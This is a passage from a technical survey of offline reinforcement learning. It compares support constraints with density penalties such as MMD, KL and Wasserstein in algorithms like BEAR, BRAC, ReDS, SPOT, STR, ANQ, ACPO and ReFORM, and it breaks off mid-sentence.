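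BEAR also computes MMD on the values before tanh is applied, because tanh's gradient nearly vanishes at large inputs. With the Gaussian kernel at σ = 20, the limit allows a move of one unit in these values, but how much that changes the action depends on the starting value. Going from 0 to 1 changes the action from 0 to 0.76, while going from 2 to 3 changes it only from 0.96 to 0.995.

The size of the permitted move doesn't depend on how spread out the data are. If a careful human demonstrator's actions have a standard deviation of 0.05 before tanh, a move of one unit is 20 standard deviations.

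### What later experiments found

Simulations by Zhou and colleagues agree with these calculations. They first compared data from a standard Gaussian with policies that had the same mean and different spreads. A support constraint should accept every narrower policy, because each lies within the data's support. Sampled MMD roughly did so only with a Gaussian kernel and a large σ. (With the Laplacian kernel of width 20, exact MMD would stay under BEAR's limit only if the policy's standard deviation were at least about 0.6 times that of the data.) They then used data spread evenly over the ranges from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. MMD was not lowest in the middle of either range with any kernel they tried, and with a large σ it was lowest at 0, in the gap. The Gaussian kernel with a large σ thus gives a policy the most freedom on single-peaked data but favors a policy in the gap on two-peaked data.

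Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test with learning included. They generated 10,000 two-dimensional actions in four tight clusters, one of which had the highest average reward. A single Gaussian policy can't cover all four clusters, but a support constraint would allow it to concentrate on the best one. BEAR instead scattered its actions. They attribute this to an inaccurate model of the data as well as the limited policy, so MMD alone does not explain the failure. They also describe BEAR as using a conditional variational autoencoder to model the data, which is more flexible than the single Gaussian in the original appendix.

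Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that the case for sampled MMD as a support constraint is largely empirical. They also found BEAR unstable on Adroit, a harder set of tasks for a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. In five of the six runs they highlight, BEAR's performance peaked very early and then fell, sometimes back to where it started. The drops began within five epochs of the estimated Q-values rising far above the actual returns.

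That is the bootstrapping error that BEAR was meant to prevent. It was worst on narrow human demonstrations, perhaps partly because the size of the permitted move is fixed. To address it, they kept the MMD penalty and gave less weight to training targets with uncertain Q-value estimates. On human demonstrations of twirling a pen, this raised the score from −1 to 65 (0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert). They also normalized the Q-networks' weights on these tasks, but adding only that normalization to BEAR made its performance worse.

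*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the SPOT algorithm, tests this most directly, because it measures support instead of inferring it from returns. Wu and colleagues trained a separate model of the behavior policy's density and used it to evaluate the actions that each trained policy chose. They measured how strictly a method kept to the data by the 5th percentile of these densities, the value that 5% of the chosen actions fell below. BEAR, tried with MMD limits of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, performed poorly and satisfied only a loose constraint compared with the other methods. They concluded that it does not effectively prevent out-of-distribution actions. However, the density estimates come from a learned model, and the plot leaves out BEAR's failed runs.

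### What survives of the claim

BEAR's goal of constraining support has lasted better than its use of MMD to do so. *LASER* (2026) still says that a learned policy should satisfy the support constraint, and notes that many earlier algorithms regularize a statistical distance instead. The analysis of Π_ε doesn't depend on MMD. Kumar and colleagues left open how to match supports in a theoretically sound way in high-dimensional continuous action spaces.

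Like a support constraint, BEAR lets a policy settle on one action near the data's average when the data have a single peak and the kernel is a wide Gaussian. If a policy keeps the data's mean but has a tenth of the standard deviation, its reverse KL from the data is about 1.8 nats and grows without limit as the policy narrows further, so a KL penalty would discourage the narrowing. The exact MMD² is about 0.000005 and barely changes. This difference could help explain why BEAR beat a KL penalty on medium-quality data in the BEAR paper's own ablation, even if MMD did not keep the policy inside the support.

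## Did support matching beat KL penalties in direct comparisons?

Kumar and colleagues compared MMD with KL by changing only the constraint in BEAR. Both constraints used a fitted model of the behavior policy, so the comparison was fair in that respect. On logs from a partly trained policy, MMD gave steadier training and higher returns on the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. With KL, the Q-values on both robots tended to diverge, and the policies failed. KL worked well on logs from an expert, however, and learned faster than MMD on HalfCheetah.

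Some of the trouble came from adjusting β automatically, which was always unstable with KL. Kumar and colleagues therefore searched by hand for a β that kept KL stable. MMD still performed better on Hopper and Walker2d, and they say it did so without careful tuning.

They had expected the KL penalty to perform worse because it is too conservative. But a penalty that is too conservative should keep the policy too close to the data, with sensible Q-values. Diverging Q-values suggest that the constraint was too weak or that training had become numerically unstable. The hand-tuned runs are therefore better evidence for their explanation than the runs whose Q-values diverged.

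### One framework for all the penalties

BRAC, short for behavior regularized actor-critic, is a framework that Wu and colleagues built to change one part of an algorithm at a time. (George Tucker is an author of both the BEAR and BRAC papers.) It can apply a divergence D in two ways. With *policy regularization*, the policy at each logged state maximizes

**E[Q(s, a)] − β · D(π, π_b)**

and the training of Q stays as it was. With a *value penalty*, the policy has the same objective, but the target for Q also includes the divergence at the next state:

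**target = r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − β · D(π, π_b)]**

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.99 and the policy diverges from the data by 0.5 nats in every state. The value penalty then lowers every Q-value by 49.5, the discounted sum of future penalties. Levine and colleagues explain that the value penalty also discourages actions that lead to states where the policy would diverge more. Policy regularization doesn't account for this future divergence.

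Wu and colleagues tried four versions of D:

- **MMD** compares the policy's actions with actions from an imitation of the behavior policy, as in BEAR.
- **KL in its primal form** averages ln π(a|s) − ln π_b(a|s) over the policy's own actions. This is reverse KL, and it needs the imitation network's density.
- **KL in its dual form** estimates the same quantity without an imitation network. A second network h, with positive outputs, learns to maximize E_π[ln h(a)] − E_π_b[h(a)] + 1. The maximum is at h = π/π_b, where the expression equals reverse KL.
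- **Wasserstein distance**, also in dual form, uses a network g whose slope is at most 1. It learns to maximize E_π[g(a)] − E_π_b[g(a)].

In these terms, BEAR is policy regularization with MMD, plus its self-adjusting β and its four Q-networks.

### What BRAC found

Wu and colleagues trained a policy for each of four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator until it reached a set score, then used it to record five logs for that robot, each a million steps long. One log contains only the policy's own actions. In each of the other four, 40% of the actions come from the policy, 40% come from the policy with added noise, and 20% are entirely random.

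For every variant on every robot, they tried six policy learning rates and five penalty strengths, and kept the combination with the best average score over the five logs. They measured the scores by running the trained policies in the simulator, with five random seeds.

The table gives averages over the five logs, calculated from their results. The last four rows use the value penalty, which usually did slightly better than policy regularization.

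| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy, without noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| MMD | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
| KL, primal | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| KL, dual | 2,411 | 6,193 | 1,908 | 3,147 |
| Wasserstein | 2,487 | 5,987 | 1,957 | 2,795 |

No divergence was consistently best. MMD came first on Ant and HalfCheetah, primal KL on Hopper and dual KL on Walker2d. All four easily beat the policy that collected the data.

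These results nearly reverse those in BEAR's ablation, where KL failed on Hopper and Walker2d but did well on HalfCheetah. Here, primal KL beat MMD by 17% on Hopper, tied with it on Walker2d and trailed slightly on HalfCheetah. With policy regularization, which BEAR uses, KL still led by 7% on Hopper and tied on Walker2d, so the choice of a value penalty doesn't explain the difference.

The log without noise is the closest match to BEAR's medium-quality data. On that log for Hopper, BEAR's Q-values diverged, which gave it a score of 0. Under policy regularization on the same log, MMD with a fixed β scored 2,334 and KL scored 2,574. The failure therefore probably came from another part of BEAR rather than from MMD itself.

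Wu and colleagues also found that, at BEAR's recommended limit of 0.05, β kept rising during training. This implies that the policy almost never stayed within the limit, so BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty instead of enforcing a constraint. A tuned, fixed β did modestly but consistently better.

The bias in sampled MMD may be why the policy could not satisfy the limit. With a Laplacian kernel of width 20, four samples from each distribution, and data with a standard deviation of 1, the bias from the data sample alone adds about 0.0135 to the expected MMD², regardless of the policy. BEAR's limit allows only 0.0025, so even a perfect copy of the behavior policy would exceed it on average.

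Both papers' main comparisons therefore compare KL with a distance that doesn't reliably enforce a support constraint, despite the argument from few samples. Wu and colleagues briefly tried two divergences designed for support matching, relaxed versions of KL and Wasserstein distance. They saw no clear benefit but give no scores for these runs.

According to Levine and colleagues, the relaxed f-divergences count only actions whose ratio π/π_b exceeds a threshold. In the earlier example with ten equally likely actions, a threshold of 10 would let the policy always take the rewarded action without penalty. An action that the behavior policy takes once in 1,000 times would avoid the penalty only up to a probability of 1%. Such a penalty is close to a support constraint, so a full set of results for it would have been a more direct test than anything in the table.

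### Why the same β can make KL look worse

Wu and colleagues warn in a footnote that anyone who reuses the best MMD settings for KL will wrongly conclude that KL is worse, when the only problem is the settings. They had found in early experiments that skipping the retuning could lead to this mistake.

MMD and KL penalties are on very different scales. Two Gaussian policies with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart have a KL of 0.5 nats, but an MMD of only about 0.05 with a Gaussian kernel of width 20. If the penalty weight β is 100, the penalty is about 5 under MMD and 50 under KL. Wu and colleagues accordingly searched values of β from 3 to 300 for MMD and from 0.1 to 10 for KL.

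This doesn't fully account for BEAR's result, since Kumar and colleagues did tune β separately for KL. But they describe tuning only β, and in the BRAC experiments the policy's learning rate also had a large effect. A learning rate that suited MMD might have been wrong for KL.

Reused settings can have a large effect, as a recent experiment shows. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) keeps a policy near its data with three terms: the likelihood of the logged actions, and the squared and absolute distances between those actions and the policy's own. The full version averaged 63.7 on six tasks. Removing the squared distance without retuning the coefficients lowered the average to 49.1. Retuning raised it to 59.7, so nearly three quarters of the apparent loss came from the old coefficients.

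Some versions still performed poorly after tuning. With the likelihood term alone, which is forward KL apart from a constant, the average rose only from 7.4 to 18.7 after retuning. Tarasov and Katzschmann did not test MMD or reverse KL, so their results don't resolve the dispute over BEAR, but they show that one penalty can remain much worse than another even after its own hyperparameter search.

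They also dropped the penalty on Q's target, partly because it had made little difference in earlier ablations and would have needed another coefficient. Wu and colleagues had found that the value penalty scored better than policy regularization but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. MMD and primal KL were about equally sensitive, while the dual forms seemed more sensitive, possibly because they train an extra network against the policy.

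All these searches used the simulator to choose the settings, which someone with only a log cannot do. Wu and colleagues tested whether the learned Q-values could replace the simulator and found that they predicted performance poorly, even when they had not diverged. *D4RL* (2020), a widely used set of offline benchmarks, warns that tuning in the simulator gives overly optimistic results. The BRAC results show how well each divergence can perform with good settings, but they are weaker evidence about which one is safer to use when nobody can check the settings.

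### When the imitation network is too confident

There is another possible reason for BEAR's unstable KL runs. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, show that a KL penalty can explode if the imitation network's variance becomes too small. If the policy and the imitation are both Gaussian, with means μ and μ_b and standard deviations σ and σ_b, then

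**KL(π‖π_b) = ln(σ_b/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_b)²)/(2σ_b²) − ½**

Suppose the two means differ by 0.1. This difference contributes 0.5 nats to the KL divergence if σ_b is 0.1, and 50 nats if σ_b is 0.01. The pull on an action 0.1 away from the imitation's mean also grows 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000, because it equals the distance divided by σ_b².

Rudner and colleagues studied policies that keep training after starting from expert demonstrations. They found that an imitation network trained in the usual way made more confident predictions the further it got from the demonstrated states, when it should have made less confident ones. The KL penalty then pulled the policy hard toward those predictions where they were bad.

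To isolate the effect, they fixed the imitation's average actions, which earned 60% of the best possible performance, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow. The gradients used to train Q grew similarly.

BRAC's training adds a bonus for keeping the imitation spread out, but Rudner and colleagues found that this only partly prevents the collapse. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 was not enough either. They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain away from its data. On a door-opening task, they gave several imitations the same average actions and changed only the variance. The policy trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time, while those trained with a neural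 network's variance succeeded at most 20% of the time.

MMD cannot grow without bound like this, because with BEAR's kernels it never exceeds √2, however narrow the imitation policy is. If the KL runs failed because that policy's variance collapsed, MMD's advantage came from numerical stability and had little to do with matching support.

This explanation is far from certain, because offline training computes the penalty only at logged states, while the collapse that Rudner and colleagues observed was mostly at states away from the demonstrations. The variance could still be too small at logged states if the behavior policy is nearly deterministic or the network overfits, but Kumar and colleagues don't report the variance.

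The explanation also has to fit the cases where KL worked. KL did well on expert data, even though an expert's actions probably vary less than those of a partly trained policy, which might be expected to produce the worst explosions. But a penalty that pulls the policy onto an imitation of an expert does little harm. KL's good results on medium-quality HalfCheetah data remain unexplained.

### Data from two policies

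*BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) compared KL and MMD on six D4RL tasks with three random seeds each. KL was generally better, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues concluded. The two were similar on both Hopper tasks, and KL was slightly ahead on medium-quality data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

The difference in performance was very large on the "medium-expert" data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which combine logs from a mediocre policy and an expert. Policies trained with MMD did no better than plain imitation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to MMD, which tends to favor actions that fall between two behaviors.

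Their KL constraint differs from BRAC's in a way that matters for this question. They fix the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its actions are. KL can be written as

**KL(π‖π_b) = −entropy(π) − E_π[ln π_b(a|s)]**

so once the entropy is fixed, a limit on KL becomes a minimum for the average log-density of the policy's actions under the behavior policy. This requires the policy to act where the data are dense, but it doesn't require the policy to copy how the data are spread over those regions. With data from two policies, it can settle on either one.

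Zhang and colleagues in fact start from a goal that resembles a support constraint. They want the average density of the policy's actions under π_b to exceed a threshold, and they use KL because, at a fixed entropy, a low enough KL guarantees this. Their result is therefore a win for KL over MMD, but a poor argument against support matching. (They also don't compute KL exactly. They use an upper bound that they can calculate without drawing many samples, which reduces the noise in training.)

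Tuning is again a concern, because Zhang and colleagues list separate divergence limits for different datasets but don't describe a separate search for MMD. In their main table, BEAR, which also uses MMD, beats imitation on the two tasks where their own MMD version failed to, by 53 to 36 on the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and by 40 to 6 on Walker2d.

The same table has a result that is harder to reconcile with the claim about two behaviors. On medium-expert data for Hopper, BEAR scored 96 and the two versions of BRAC scored about 2 and 1, while BRAC+ scored 111. An MMD penalty can evidently do well on data from two policies, and a different implementation of behavior regularization can fail completely. Across the table's twelve D4RL tasks, BEAR beat BRAC with a value penalty on six and lost on six. These algorithms differ in much more than their divergence, so the split is weak evidence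 about how MMD and KL compare.

### Would these datasets reveal a difference?

Wu and colleagues think support matching is reasonable and suggest that it had little chance to help on their data. They conjecture that noise in the behavior policy adds more variety to the states the robot visits than to the actions it takes in any one state. For example, Hopper soon falls over if it acts at random, so the log contains random actions mostly in positions that the trained policy would seldom reach.

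If each state has only one cluster of actions, a support constraint offers less benefit than in the ten-action example. Wu and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more with fewer states or in contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision. They did not test either setting or measure how much actions vary within each state.

The conjecture could also apply to the medium-expert data. A mediocre policy and an expert may often visit different states, so data from both doesn't necessarily contain two clusters of actions in each state. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which MMD favors actions in the gap between two clusters, but they don't show that this happened on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

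BRAC's evaluation method may also have hidden some of the difference. Like BEAR, it samples ten actions at each step and takes the one with the highest Q-value. In the ten-action example, a policy under a KL cap of 0.5 nats chooses the rewarded action only about half the time. With ten samples, it takes that action more than 99.9% of the time if Q ranks the actions correctly. A density constraint can therefore make the trained policy too random without lowering its score much, but the policy would still be too random during training, when Q learns from its actions.

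The BRAC experiments are good evidence that, on standard robot tasks, a well-tuned KL penalty can perform as well as a well-tuned MMD penalty. They are weaker evidence about support constraints, because the main comparison doesn't include one and the datasets may not be ones where it would help. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets (2022)* gives a more specific account, in which the important factor is how much the behavior policy's randomness varies from state to state.

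## When does a support constraint pay, and how do later methods enforce it?

Kumar's lineworld needed a strong penalty in some states and a weak one in others. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues expect the same problem with real logs, such as those from driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but drivers merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them hesitant or dangerous. A good policy would copy the data closely at the light and pick the best behavior at the merge. They call such data *heteroskedastic*, the statistical term for data whose spread varies, in this case from state to state.

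### Rooms and hallways

A maze on a 24-by-16 grid illustrates the problem. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The logged move is always correct in the narrow hallways, but in the wide rooms the behavior policy moves away from the exit 80% of the time.

One of the methods they tested was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions and raises those of logged actions. After one round of training, the result is

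**Q(s, a) = target − β · [π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1]**

Averaged over the policy's own actions, the bracket equals the chi-squared divergence, so CQL applies a density constraint without stating one.

Suppose the other four actions in a room share the remaining 20% equally, so the correct move has a probability of 0.05. If the policy always makes that move, CQL lowers its value by 19β and raises the value of the wrong move by β. No move can have a value above 1, so β must be below 0.05 for the correct move to keep the higher value. In the hallways, a penalty this weak may not keep the policy away from moves that never appear in the log.

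The experiment showed the same pattern. CQL got stuck in the rooms under a strong constraint and ran into the hallway walls under a weak one. It never reached the goal at any strength tested, and neither did AWR, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to the better ones. ReDS, the paper's own method, reached the goal 80% of the time.

### How ReDS loosens the constraint

ReDS compares the policy with a reweighted version of the data. If the policy stays inside the data's support, some reweighting matches it exactly. If the policy takes an action that has probability zero in the data, no reweighting can match it, because reweighting leaves that probability at zero.

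In practice, ReDS trains an extra distribution, ρ, to imitate the logged actions that turned out badly. It weights each one by exp(−A/τ), where τ is a temperature and the *advantage* A is the action's Q-value minus the average for that state. CQL lowers Q-values under the policy π, while ReDS lowers them under an equal mix of π and ρ. CQL's correction therefore disappears when π = π_b, and the ReDS correction disappears when

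**π = 2π_b − ρ**

In a hallway, π_b and ρ both put all their probability on the one logged move, so this policy does too. If ρ puts all its probability on the wrong move in a room, the formula gives that move a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8, and each of the others 0.1 instead of 0.05.

The equal mix therefore loosens the density constraint in the rooms but does not remove it. If ρ made up 80% of the mix, the wrong move's probability would fall to zero. Singh and colleagues call the equal weights arbitrary, but in this example the weights determine how close ReDS comes to a support constraint.

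### Measuring uneven behavior

Their theory uses a quantity called *differential concentrability*:

**C_diff = E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²]**

Here s₁ and s₂ are two states that the policy visits, drawn independently, D(s) is the policy's divergence from the data in state s, and μ(s) is how common the state is in the log. Suppose a hallway state and a room state each make up half of the log and half of the policy's visits. A policy that always moves correctly has a reverse KL of 0 in the hallway and ln 20, or about 3 nats, in the room, so C_diff is about 3. If the divergence were 3 nats in both states, C_diff would be zero. But C_diff can be large even when the divergence is the same everywhere, if some states are much rarer than others.

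A larger C_diff provably limits how much a density-constrained policy can safely improve on the data, even with the best possible β. Staying safe then requires a stronger penalty, which leaves less room to improve.

State frequencies are hard to estimate when states are continuous, so the experiments use a simpler measure, the standard deviation of D(s) across the log for a policy trained with CQL. On AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, it was 2 for both of the standard datasets measured. The experiments also used new "noisy" datasets, where the randomness of the behavior depends on the region of the maze, and "biased" ones, where the behavior favors certain routes. The standard deviation was 18 for the noisy data and 9 for the biased data.

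| Dataset | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS won clearly on the noisy data, where the spread was largest. On the biased data, it tied with CQL in the medium maze and lost in the large one. BEAR scored 0 on the noisy data in the medium maze, but this is little evidence about support constraints because BEAR's kernel distance doesn't reliably enforce one.

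These averages come from only three seeds. Every method was run with its settings from the matching D4RL task, and the best checkpoint from each run was chosen by testing in the simulator.

Tests with a simulated robot arm showed a similar pattern. On an easy sorting task with a spread of 8, CQL and ReDS both succeeded about 31% of the time. On a harder version with a spread of 60, ReDS succeeded 23% of the time and CQL 6%. On a pick-and-place task with a spread of 49, ReDS succeeded 15% of the time, CQL 6.5% and the behavior policy 4%.

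### Does this explain the null results?

According to Singh and colleagues, support constraints show little benefit on standard benchmarks because the policies that collected those datasets are about equally random in every state, so a single penalty coefficient works well enough. This could also explain why BRAC's brief test of relaxed divergences showed no clear gain, since much of the variety in its logs came from added noise.

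They measured the spread only for D4RL's mazes, not for the locomotion tasks used in most earlier comparisons. Uneven behavior also can't be the only condition under which support constraints help, because later support-constrained methods have beaten density-constrained ones on those same locomotion tasks. The upper bound on density-constrained policies suggests that a support constraint should also help when the behavior policy is poor overall, even if it is equally poor everywhere.

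### Penalizing low density

The most direct approach is to estimate how likely the behavior policy was to take each action and penalize unlikely ones. SPOT, by Wu and colleagues (a different team from BRAC's), trains a policy that outputs one action per state, π(s), to maximize

**Q(s, π(s)) + β · ln π_b(π(s)|s)**

This is the reverse KL penalty without its entropy term, so it does not penalize the policy for concentrating on one action. It still penalizes rarer actions more heavily. In the maze example, the penalty for the correct move exceeds the penalty for the wrong one by β · ln 16, or about 2.8β, although the data support both. Like BEAR's limit, the constraint applies only on average over states.

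SPOT has to estimate the density of the policy's own actions, including ones that may not be in the estimator's training data. Its estimator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes each action as a few random variables and reconstructs the action from them. Replacing the VAE with a single Gaussian lowered performance, especially on AntMaze and on datasets that combine data from a mediocre policy and an expert.

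The closest density-constrained comparison is TD3+BC, which builds on the same base algorithm but penalizes the distance from logged actions. On nine locomotion datasets, SPOT scored 773 in total and TD3+BC scored 677. On six AntMaze datasets, the totals were 360 and 120. Wu and colleagues used the simulator to tune SPOT's β but took the locomotion scores for TD3+BC from an earlier paper, so some of the gap could come from tuning. SPOT performed poorly on AntMaze when they built it on another standard algorithm, so the base algorithm also mattered.

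### Moving away from the data in small steps

A second approach lets the policy move away from the data gradually, without giving probability to anything new. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from methods such as AWAC, which imitate each logged action with weight exp(A/β). This is equivalent to improving the policy under a KL constraint centered on the behavior policy. Their algorithm, STR, centers the constraint on the current policy instead:

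**new π(a|s) ∝ current π(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β)**

Multiplying a zero probability by a positive number leaves it at zero, so the support stays the same even though the other probabilities can change greatly. Suppose the best action makes up 5% of the data, and its advantage exceeds that of every other action by β. AWAC's target gives that action a probability of about 12%, however long training runs. STR's target gives it 51% after three updates and 95% after six.

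STR trains on logged actions, so it has to weight each one by π/π_b to mimic samples from the current policy. It needs to estimate π_b only at logged actions, where the estimator has data. But if the estimate for an action is too low, that action gets too much weight. The weights also become noisier as the policy moves away from the data, so STR normalizes them within each batch to reduce the noise.

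A VAE worked about as well as a Gaussian here, but when training started from a random policy instead of an imitation of the data, Q-values on Hopper's expert data rose far too high. STR's Q-targets use the policy's own actions, so a policy that starts outside the support can still introduce errors.

Comparing STR with AWAC is among the most direct tests of support constraints against density constraints, because both methods use weighted imitation and differ mainly in where they center the constraint. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, STR averaged 13 to 16 points more than AWAC on random, medium, replay and medium-expert data, but only 5 points more on pure expert data. The gain on random data is more consistent with the upper bound than with uneven behavior, since a random policy is presumably about equally random everywhere. STR also beat AWAC at every constraint strength tried, so a badly chosen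 β for AWAC does not explain the difference.

### Dividing by the behavior probability

InAC, a 2023 algorithm by Xiao and colleagues, removes the influence of the data's probabilities in one step. As *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* describes it, InAC imitates each logged action with weight

**exp(A/β) / π_b(a|s)**

In the maze, the correct move appears in 5% of the log, so dividing by its frequency gives it a factor of 20. The wrong move appears in 80% and gets a factor of 1.25. The total influence of the two moves then differs only by their advantage, so the policy favors the better move.

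The result depends heavily on the estimate of π_b. If the estimate for the correct move is 0.005 instead of 0.05, that move counts ten times as much as it should. An action that appears in the log once by accident could be overweighted in the same way, even though nobody can estimate its advantage reliably.

### Using only the actions in the log

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does not need to estimate π_b, because its Q-learning uses only the values of logged actions. It trains a state value V(s) on these Q-values, using a squared error weighted by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below V. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q-value among the logged actions. The target for Q is r + γV(s′).

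With τ below 1, V still depends on how common each action is. If 5% of the logged actions are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, V is 0.32 with τ at 0.9 and 0.84 at 0.99. The value passed back to earlier states can therefore be much lower than the value of a rare good action. IQL also produces its final policy by weighted imitation, which favors common actions.

IQL doesn't use a behavior model, which could be inaccurate, but it can't learn from actions near the logged ones. It beat SPOT by 392 to 360 on D4RL's AntMaze data, but did worse than CQL on all four of the new maze datasets by Singh and colleagues.

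### Searching near logged actions

ANQ, by Mao and colleagues, allows any action within a certain distance of a logged one. An auxiliary network searches for the best action near each logged action, and IQL's weighted error then picks out the best of those results. ANQ allows a larger distance around actions with a low advantage than around good ones, so that the search can move away from bad behavior. In practice, it penalizes distance instead of setting a hard limit.

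They prove that with enough logged actions in a given state, these neighborhoods approximate the behavior policy's support there. The number of actions required grows quickly with the action dimension. For a robot with six motors, halving the radius requires roughly 64 times as many. Few logs with continuous states contain nearly enough actions in any one state, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

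ANQ needs no density estimate, but it assumes that actions close together have similar values. If the actions in the data cluster at −1 and +1, a radius of 1 allows every action between them. Mao and colleagues found that Q-values diverged in some runs when the distance penalty was too weak, and that performance fell toward that of an in-sample method when it was too strong.

The table compares the methods on D4RL. The locomotion totals cover 15 datasets and the AntMaze totals cover six. A score of 100 on one dataset roughly matches an expert. STR's totals come from its own paper and the others come from the ANQ paper. IQL and CQL have the same scores in both papers.

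| Method | Constraint | What it must estimate besides Q and V | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | density | nothing | 975 | 132 |
| CQL | density | nothing | 1,010 | 218 |
| TD3+BC | density | nothing | 1,013 | 120 |
| IQL | logged actions | nothing | 1,033 | 392 |
| SPOT | support | density of the policy's actions | 1,140 | 360 |
| STR | support | density of logged actions | 1,162 | 430 |
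| ANQ | neighborhoods | the best action near each logged one | 1,195 | 442 |

The support-based methods and ANQ did best on locomotion. On AntMaze, the largest gap was between the density methods and the rest. IQL beat SPOT there without modeling support, so how a method trains Q can matter as much as its constraint.

Mao and colleagues also mixed random and expert data in different proportions and compared ANQ with CQL, IQL and SPOT. ANQ generally performed best, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell. When they discarded part of the AntMaze data, which makes the behavior policy harder to model, ANQ also outperformed the other methods.

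### One setting from support to imitation

Some of these methods differ only in how strongly they favor common actions. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) puts them on one scale. Its best policy has the form

**π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s)^k · exp(Q(s, a)/β)**

When k is 0, as in InAC, the policy does not weight actions by their probability in the data. When k is 1, as in AWAC, the policy is the solution under a reverse KL penalty. When k is very large, the policy copies the most common actions regardless of their value.

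In the maze, suppose the correct move is worth 1, every other move is worth 0, and β is 0.3. The policy then makes the correct move 88% of the time when k is 0, 60% when k is 1, and 10% when k is 2.

At the support end of the scale, where k is 0, the formula alone excludes no actions, because a Gaussian model of π_b gives every action a positive density and any positive number to the power of zero is 1. Fitting the policy only to logged actions provides protection against unsupported actions.

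The algorithm, ACPO, sets a minimum for the average log-density of the policy's actions under π_b. It raises k when the average falls below this minimum and lowers k otherwise. In the experiments, k usually rose early in training, when Q-values were least reliable, and then fell. Because every state shares the same k, ACPO still can't be strict in a hallway and loose in a room.

To isolate the effect of k, the experiments kept the training of Q the same and compared ACPO with three fixed settings, one each for support, KL and imitation. ACPO did best on all six datasets, so no single setting was best throughout training. Against other algorithms, the results were more mixed:

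- **D4RL locomotion (nine datasets).** ACPO scored 803, SPOT 773 and IQL 693. DTQL, which uses a diffusion model, was close behind ACPO at 798.
- **AntMaze.** ACPO scored 432, behind two diffusion-based methods at 451 and 445.
- **Kitchen (two datasets of multi-step household tasks).** ACPO scored 137 and IQL 99. SPOT scored 0 and TD3+BC about 1, so a support penalty and a density penalty both failed.
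- **NeoRL2 (seven datasets modeled on industrial, medical and other practical problems).** ACPO scored 512 and TD3+BC 449, while the data itself scored 426. ACPO was best on four of the seven, but on one safety task every method scored below the data.

On two Walker2d datasets, a VAE density model did worse than a Gaussian one because it gave too much density to actions outside the data. This is the reverse of SPOT's result, so a more flexible model isn't always safer.

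### Building the support into the policy

Two 2026 methods avoid a density penalty by limiting what the policy can output. ReFORM, by Zhang and colleagues, first trains a *flow* model to imitate the log. This model turns random noise, drawn uniformly from a ball, into an action step by step. A second flow then learns which noise to feed into the first to get high Q-values, and a correction at each step keeps that noise inside the ball. The policy can therefore produce only actions that the imitation model could produce, but it can give them any probabilities.

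This guarantee applies to the imitation model's support, which may differ from the data's. A flow model maps noise to actions continuously, and the ball of noise is connected, so the possible actions also form a connected region. If the data have two separate clusters, some noise must produce actions in the gap between them. The imitation model rarely draws that noise, but the second flow can learn to produce it if Q is too high for those actions. ReFORM has no threshold like the one in Π_ε to rule out such improbable actions.

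Zhang and colleagues tested ReFORM in 40 settings from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Half used clean expert data and half used noisy data from a much worse policy. They mainly compared ReFORM with FQL, which penalizes Wasserstein distance, at three penalty strengths. A strength tuned for the clean data did well there but much worse on the noisy data, where a penalty ten times weaker was better. ReFORM had the best overall results on both kinds of data with one set of hyperparameters, although the weaker FQL penalty roughly matched it at scores near 0.9 on the noisy data. When ReFORM's bounded noise was replaced with unbounded Gaussian noise, it learned nothing in their test.

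When the data came from an expert, ReFORM also learned more slowly than methods with a distance penalty, because nothing pulled it toward the expert's actions.

*LASER* (2026) reports that limiting the support isn't enough. In a small navigation task, a policy restricted to supported actions settled on a false peak in Q and got stuck against a wall. LASER keeps the noise ball but adds a reward for entropy, so that the policy tries a wider range of supported actions during training. For a fixed Q, the best distribution over noise z is

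**π(z|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, z)/β)** inside the ball

where Q(s, z) is the value of the action that the noise produces. The paper presents the entropy term as separate from closeness to the behavior policy. If the imitation model is accurate, however, they are the same. Uniform noise produces actions distributed as π_b, so weighting the noise by exp(Q/β) produces actions distributed as

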